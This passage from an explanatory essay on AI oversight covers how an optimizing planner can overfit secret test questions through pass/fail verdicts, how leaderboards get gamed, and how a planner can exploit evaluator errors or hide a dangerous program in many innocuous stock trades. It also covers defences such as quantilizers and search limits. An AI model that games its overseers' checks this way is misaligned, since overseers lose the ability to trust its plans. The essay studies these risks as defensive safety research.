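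In words, no matter what the outsider learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of $X$ is what they expect the overseer's estimate to be. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that waste reaches the river at 1%, and the outsider then learns that the planner's choices make sense only if the chance is 60%. If this would make the outsider doubt the 1%, the overseer doesn't dominate the planner.

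The definition is about trust, so it depends on who the outsider is. Universality means that the outsider doesn't expect a trick devised by the planner to work, though it still might. *Towards formalizing universality* also concedes that someone who selects among a great many computations may find one that tricks the overseer. It suggests applying the condition to the whole process, including the selection.

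This matters for a planner because searching through a million plans is this kind of selection. Even a brute-force search reveals that the plan it picked had a higher payoff than 919,999 others. In the factory, an overseer who knew this and how payoff and harm are related would put the risk at 68% instead of 2.2%, which would be reason enough to refuse the plan without knowing which harm it carried.

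Nobody yet knows how to build an overseer that meets the condition. Christiano calls his definition preliminary and doubts that any of the practical designs he lists would satisfy it without further mechanisms. The condition also wouldn't cover harms that neither the planner nor the overseer knows about.

### Learning from verdicts on a secret list

The planner can also adapt its plans to earlier verdicts. Keeping the questions secret slows this down but doesn't prevent it if the overseer keeps using the same ones.

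Suppose an overseer vets plans for dispatching a city's ambulances. Nobody can ask about every possible emergency, so the overseer draws $n$ of them at random, keeps them secret, and asks whether an ambulance would arrive in time for each. The plan's score is the share of yes answers, which estimates its success rate over all emergencies. The overseer announces only whether the score reached the pass mark, then uses the same $n$ emergencies to vet the next plan.

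For a plan that doesn't depend on the secret cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is wrong by more than $\tau$:

$$P(\text{error}>\tau)\le 2e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

With 1,000 cases, the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

Now suppose the planner has already received $t$ verdicts. Each is a pass or a fail, so it carries at most one bit, and there are at most $2^t$ possible sequences. If the planner makes no random choices, each sequence leads to one particular next plan, which gives at most $2^t$ candidates. None of these candidates depends on the secret cases, because only the verdicts determine which one the planner submits. If the scores of all the candidates are accurate, so is the score of the one it submits. The chance that at least one is wrong by more than $\tau$ is at most the sum of the separate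 chances, $2^t\cdot 2e^{-2n\tau^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{t\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For large $t$, this grows like $\sqrt{t/n}$. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the possible error rises from 4.3 percentage points before any verdicts to 19 after 100 verdicts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this argument, in which the risk depends on how many bits it takes to describe everything the test has revealed.

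The formula gives an upper limit, but errors of about this size can occur. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning contests in which contestants submit predictions for hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that are right at least half the time, and takes a majority vote among them for each label.

With 4,000 labels, a list that the attacker keeps is right only about 50.6% of the time on average. But after 1,000 submissions the attacker has about 500 such lists, and by a normal approximation their majority vote is right about 61% of the time. On new labels, the vote would still be right only half the time. The attack uses only whether each list scored at least 50%, so pass-or-fail verdicts would be enough.

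### Rationing the feedback

The planner learns less if fewer sequences of verdicts are possible. Suppose the overseer requires a good answer to every one of the $n$ secret questions, and the planner submits plans until one passes. Before its first pass, the planner hears only rejections, so it would submit the same plans in the same order whatever the secret questions were. A plan that would fail a share $\varepsilon$ of all the questions in the pool passes with a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The chance that any such plan passes within $t$ tries is therefore at most

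$$t(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With 1,000 secret questions and a million tries, the overseer can be 95% confident that the plan that passes would fail less than 1.7% of the pool. This is a strong guarantee after so many tries, although the 1.7% could include the question about deaths. The guarantee no longer holds if the overseer reuses the questions for further plans, because the planner then receives a mixture of passes and fails.

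Dwork and colleagues extend this idea in a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no queries about hidden data but shuts down after a set number of failures. In the ambulance example, with 1,000 secret cases and 95% confidence, a limit of five failures would restrict the error as follows:

| Earlier verdicts | Largest error with no limit on failures | Largest error with at most five failures |
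|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 59 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | no useful limit | 15 points |

Their main proposal is a *reusable holdout*. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside for testing. The analyst can study a separate training set freely, but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the average result on the two sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus random noise, the algorithm returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

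The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them exceed the threshold. But the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of that size, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and as many holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. An analyst used both sets to choose 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to 50%. When 20 of the measurements carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

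An overseer could likewise give the planner practice questions, keep a second set secret, and tell the planner only whether its plans do about as well on the secret questions as on the practice ones.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is a simpler method for contests. It announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Since scores run from 0 to 1, they can improve by that margin only about $1/\eta$ times. Describing when each improvement happened and what the new score was takes roughly $\log t$ bits, so the contestant learns about $(\log t)/\eta$ bits in total instead of $t$. With this in place of $t$ in the earlier formula, and the margin itself counted as an error, the total is roughly

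$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{\eta\,n}} .$$

A larger margin reveals less but makes the leaderboard less precise. The best compromise is to set $\eta$ near $(\log t/n)^{1/3}$, which makes the error about the same size. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 then increases the possible error by about 26%, whereas $\sqrt{t/n}$ increases tenfold. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{(\log t)/n}$, even if contestants choose all their submissions in advance.

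Blum and Hardt simulated the random-guessing attack and found that a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically had only a small bias, while ordinary scoring was badly wrong. When they used this version to rescore 1,785 submissions from a real contest, the rankings hardly changed.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that contestants can still overfit severely under the Ladder when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant uses. An overseer should therefore add up the feedback that all copies of a planner receive, since they could pool what they learn.

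### Contests and leaderboards

Most real contests have shown much less overfitting than the theory allows. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, divides its hidden test data into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the private part alone decides the final ranking. If contestants have fitted their submissions to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

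Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of overfitting from repeated use of the public data. The effects were somewhat less clear among the best submissions but typically small, for example under one percentage point of accuracy. Most contests with large gaps between the scores had some other problem. In one, the organizers split recordings from seven people in a way that made the public and private data differ. Another had only 400 public test examples and 100 private ones.

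Contestants who try to exploit the public score can still gain from it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more contests with large gaps and warns that public scores are easy to overfit. It includes several of these contests because their gaps were the largest, so they don't contradict the finding that most contests have small gaps.

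Blum and Hardt suggest why overfitting is often mild. Contestants who use the public score only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Submissions also tend to be similar. In the contest that Blum and Hardt rescored, the top 50 scores rose and fell together across different splits of the test data, so these submissions revealed less about the hidden labels than 50 unrelated guesses would have.

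*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site allowed a few companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons instead of half. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

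Part of a gain like this can be real, because one version may be better than the others, and the rest is luck. Suppose all the versions are equally good, and random voting gives each score an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of ten scores will then be too high by about $1.5\sigma$ on average, and the highest of 27 by about $2\sigma$.

A Kaggle contestant can also pick a submission for its lucky public score, but a separate set of data then decides the ranking, so the luck doesn't carry over. On Chatbot Arena, companies picked the winning version using the same votes that determined its published score. This problem can arise even without a fixed list of questions, since the site's users write new ones every day. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no option to retract it, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

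A model can also adapt to the kind of question people tend to ask, even when the questions are new. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Even a carefully guarded test can receive so many submissions that the theory no longer guarantees accurate scores. By 2024, organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For these numbers $\sqrt{t/n}$ is 10, while no score can be wrong by more than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, though these numbers don't show that it happened.

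The Kaggle results offer an overseer little reassurance, because a planner that compares a million plans and submits the best is more like a company picking its luckiest version than an ordinary Kaggle contestant. The overseer would do better to copy Kaggle's use of private test data, with one set of questions for the planner's search and another saved for the plan it finally proposes. If that plan fails, the overseer has to draw a new final set before considering another plan, because the planner has learned something about the old set. As with any random draw, a harm that no question in the pool covers would still get through.

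## Limiting how hard the planner searches

With the same eight questions, a random passing plan in the factory has a 2.2% risk of harm, while the best of 920,000 has a 68% risk. The overseer can therefore reduce the damage from missing questions, without identifying them, by making the planner search less hard. In Marklund and colleagues' model, limited optimization can beat both random behavior and full optimization. The practical difficulty is choosing what to limit and by how much.

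### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed one way to limit the search in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted set of plans, in which plan $a$ has probability $D(a)$. It ranks the plans by payoff, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random. With $q=1$ it draws from the whole trusted set, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

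Throwing away the rest of the set makes each remaining plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. So if $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that plan $a$ does, the expected harm from the quantilizer's distribution $Q$ is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The proof uses nothing about $c$, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought to ask about.

No other method with this guarantee has a higher average payoff than a quantilizer. If a method chose some plan more than $1/q$ times as often as sampling from the trusted set would, a harm found only in that plan would break the guarantee. Every method with the guarantee is therefore subject to the same cap. A quantilizer achieves the highest average payoff possible under the cap by putting as much probability as it allows on the plans with the highest payoffs.

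If the factory's passing plans are the trusted set, all equally likely, the results are:

| Planner | Guaranteed risk of harm | Actual risk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing plan ($q=1$) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.02 |
| $q=0.5$ | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| $q=0.1$ | 22% | 8% | 1.8 |
| $q=0.01$ | none | 18% | 2.7 |
| Best passing plan | none | 68% | 5.1 |

At $q=0.1$ the guaranteed bound is much higher than the actual risk because it covers the case where every harmful plan is in the top tenth. At $q=0.01$ the bound is 217%, so it doesn't limit the risk.

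The owner gives up a lot of payoff for this safety, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harms are. If each harm cancels 10 units of payoff, the average net value is about $-0.2$ for a random passing plan, $1.0$ for the quantilizer's choice at $q=0.1$, and $-1.7$ for the best plan. If each harm cancels only one unit, the best plan is worth about $4.4$ and the quantilizer's choice $1.7$, so the owner should let the planner maximize.

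### What the guarantee depends on

The bound multiplies the risk in the trusted set, so the set must already be very safe. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. If one in a thousand of the plans that human engineers propose is harmful, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has at most a 1% risk. But if a model can predict the engineers' actions with near certainty, the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from.

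The method is easy to carry out with a moderate $q$. For example, the planner can draw 1,000 plans from the trusted set and pick one at random from the best 100. The method takes a lot of computation when good plans are so rare that the planner has to search for them. According to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

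A simpler planner would stop at the first plan with a good enough payoff. That plan could be to build a second AI that maximizes the payoff, since this is a very effective way to reach any target. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if people rarely delegate to such an AI, because the plan would then be rare in the trusted set.

The guarantee also weakens when the planner acts many times. If the owner quantilizes ten plans separately at $q=0.1$, each plan is at most ten times more likely than in the trusted set, but a particular combination of them can be $10^{10}$ times more likely. Taylor's example is an AI that buys or sells one share of stock every minute. No single trade looks strange, but a million of them could encode a dangerous program, which another computer might record and run. Treating all the decisions as a single plan restores the original bound but leaves the planner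 less room to improve each one.

Ordinary plans may also do good that the payoff omits. Suppose the engineers' plans usually include training apprentices, which costs money. A quantilizer that ranks plans by savings will tend to drop the training, and the bound on harm doesn't cover lost benefits. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) showed that a quantilizer has the best guarantee if the omitted part of a plan's value has an upper limit but could be arbitrarily bad. If the omitted part could also be arbitrarily good, only copying the trusted set has any guarantee.

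Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted set. In one, the aim was to hop forward, but the reward measured how far the hopper leaned. The system that maximized this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better on the true aim than maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did much better in the hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution the guarantee applies to.

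### Measuring the search

To limit a search, the overseer needs a measure of how strong it is. A common one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of how much likelier the search makes the plans it chooses:

$$K=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{D(a)} .$$

For a planner that draws $n$ plans from $D$ and keeps the best, this has a simple form. Give each plan a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, so that a random plan is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and

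$$K=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.19 for the best of two, 1.4 for the best of ten and 12.8 for the best of a million.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if there are two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ gets. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice in $n$ draws.

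Limiting the number of draws gives a stronger guarantee. The planner can choose only a plan it has drawn, so with $n$ draws it is at most $n$ times as likely to choose any particular plan as with one. The expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times that of a single draw from the trusted set, the same bound as for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$. In the factory, the best of ten random passing plans has a 7% risk and an average payoff of 1.6, close to the figures for $q=0.1$.

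Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to quality as the divergence grows. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller proxy models learned from its preferences. When the researchers selected the best of $n$ answers by the proxy, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt K ,$$

which rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. They did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data.

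Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the proxy learns from $M$ pairwise comparisons. If a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over an unselected response is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

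More search helps only until $K$ reaches the second term. When the planner picks the best of $n$ candidates, $K$ is close to $\ln n$, so the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly, and doubling its upper limit requires going from about 1,000 relevant comparisons to about a trillion.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and $n$ up to 8,192. The peak gold score fitted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, and much better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest proxy, they could not statistically distinguish the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit from a $\ln M$ fit.

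This law has the same weakness as Marklund and colleagues' bound when applied to a question list, because one good question covers so many plans that it might make it safe to search much harder. The result is still a reason to consider how much the overseer knows when setting the strength of the search.

The overseer could instead increase $n$ until results start to get worse, but this requires measuring the true reward, including any harm that the questions leave out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has only one turning point as $n$ grows, which would make the peak easy to recognize from those measurements.

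### When errors have heavy tails

Developers often limit training by penalizing the KL divergence from the original model. This penalty is weaker protection than a quantilizer because it limits an average. A planner can choose something extreme on rare occasions and still keep the average low by behaving normally the rest of the time.

Suppose the chance that a plan from the trusted set scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. This is a *heavy tail*: extreme scores are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. One plan in a trillion then scores above a million. Let the planner choose from those plans 0.1% of the time and draw from the trusted set otherwise. Its divergence is only about

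$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}-0.001\approx 0.02,$$

a tenth of the divergence from choosing the best of two plans. But its average score rises by more than 1,000. If those scores come from errors in the payoff, the plans are no better than before, and if they come from an uncovered harm, the planner causes it a billion times as often. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would choose such plans at most ten times as often as the trusted set.

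*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result that if the error in a reward has a heavy tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with very little divergence from the original model while being no more useful than it. This can't happen with a normal distribution, because the probability of an extreme score falls so fast that choosing one even occasionally requires a large divergence. The paper also shows that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty on divergence can make the model arbitrarily useful.

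Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so the theorem does not show that current training fails in this way. They warn that future rewards may differ, since many real quantities have heavy tails. The money a plan saves could easily have heavy tails too.

The best of $n$ does not have this weakness. *Rényi divergence* is a family of measures that give more weight to extreme changes in probability as their order increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it for the best of $n$ at every order $\alpha$ by

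$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, this approaches $\ln n$, which again means no plan becomes more than $n$ times as likely. An overseer worried about rare disasters should cap the largest increase in any plan's probability instead of the average increase.

### Vetoes that the planner never learns from

The overseer can also use the questions only to filter finished plans, keeping every verdict out of the planner's training and objective. The planner still searches for plans with a high payoff, but it does not select them for passing the questions.

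One benefit of limiting the search is that rejections still serve as a warning. If the factory's planner ignores the questions, about 75% of the plans it proposes include a harm that the questions cover. An overseer who sees that many rejections should suspect that the planner is also choosing harms that no question covers. If the planner has learned to pass, the overseer no longer gets this warning, even though the uncovered harms remain. Training on the verdicts may also teach a model to do well on the questions at the expense of everything else, as happened in the medical rubric experiments.

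The drawback is that most proposals fail, so the owner will want to try again. If the planner submits its plans in order of payoff, the chance that an uncovered harm gets through rises from 19% with one try to 32% with two, 43% with three and 55% with five. With no limit on tries, it reaches 68%, the same as when the planner searches against the list itself.

Developers can reintroduce the same selection without noticing. If they adjust the planner whenever too many of its plans are rejected, or build 20 planners and keep the one whose plans pass most often, they are optimizing against the question list themselves. To avoid this, they would have to investigate why plans are rejected without using the pass rate to choose a planner.

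Retries are much less dangerous with a quantilizer. Suppose it draws from the top tenth of all million plans, before the overseer asks any questions. About 33% of those plans are harmful. On the first try, the overseer rejects 26% of proposals, a harmless plan passes 67% of the time, and a plan with an uncovered harm passes 6.6% of the time. If the quantilizer keeps drawing until a plan passes, the chance of an uncovered harm rises only to about 9%. Each new draw comes from the same distribution, so even unlimited retries do not push the planner toward the extreme plans at the top.

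### Should the planner have the right values instead?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the whole arrangement is a mistake. His target is any design in which one part of a system proposes plans and aims for the highest possible rating from an evaluator. His argument runs as follows:

1. A planner built to get high ratings aims at ratings. If the evaluator rates plans by how many diamonds they produce, diamonds matter to the planner only as a way to get a good rating.
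2. Any evaluator that people could actually build will overrate some plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Some of them will get ratings that are absurdly high.
3. A planner that is good at finding high ratings will find those plans.
4. The designers have therefore built one part of the system to look for flaws in another, and then have to defend against it. They should build a planner that values diamonds itself.

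Turner compares two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains from any trick that would fool her. The other wants to work hard. He may misjudge what that takes, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself, and he will try to avoid a plan if he notices that it might fool him.

Turner objects to making the rating the goal and to searching every possible plan for the highest-rated one. The argument does not rule out grades during training, because a grade can shape what a model values without becoming its goal. It also does not apply to someone who thinks of five plans and picks the one that seems best.

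Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, accepts that strong search exploits an evaluator's errors. He disputes the last step, because the designers could make similar errors when they instill the values. A mother, for example, might end up with a child who values challenges and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Designers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones during training might reward a planner for making pictures, which it would then pursue with all its ability. The planner would not see itself as exploiting an error, but its designers would be no better off.

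Shah therefore compares the two designs as whole systems, including the people who build them. One can go wrong because of a bad evaluator and the other because of bad values, and he is unsure which is worse in practice. He also rejects the strongest form of the second premise, because an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect if the planner can't find its errors.

Turner answers that values can tolerate more error. People's love for their families is imperfect and varies from hour to hour without leading to disaster, whereas a single plan with a wildly inflated rating can ruin a search for the highest-rated plan. A defender of his position adds that, under the evaluator design, the planner would have an incentive to fool the evaluator even if training worked exactly as intended. Shah replies that two small errors may be better than one large one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether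 slightly wrong values in a very capable planner would lead to slightly worse outcomes or to terrible ones, and neither has evidence from such a planner.

If the reporter is truthful, the second premise still holds in a different form. No plan gets a false answer, but plans can still pass if they cause harms that none of the questions cover, and even a brute-force search that isn't designed to deceive the overseer can find such plans. Turner's proposal would help here if it worked, because the overseer would not need a question about the cleaner if the planner cared about the cleaner. But an overseer who could be sure that the planner cared would have little need for the list of questions.

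Turner also expects realistic planners to consider only a few plans and to avoid whole regions where they might fool themselves. Shah replies that a small number is no safeguard unless you know how the planner came up with those plans. The factory example supports Shah's point. If the planner draws three passing plans at random and picks the best, the risk of harm is about 4%. The risk rises to about 68% if each of the three is already the best of 300,000.
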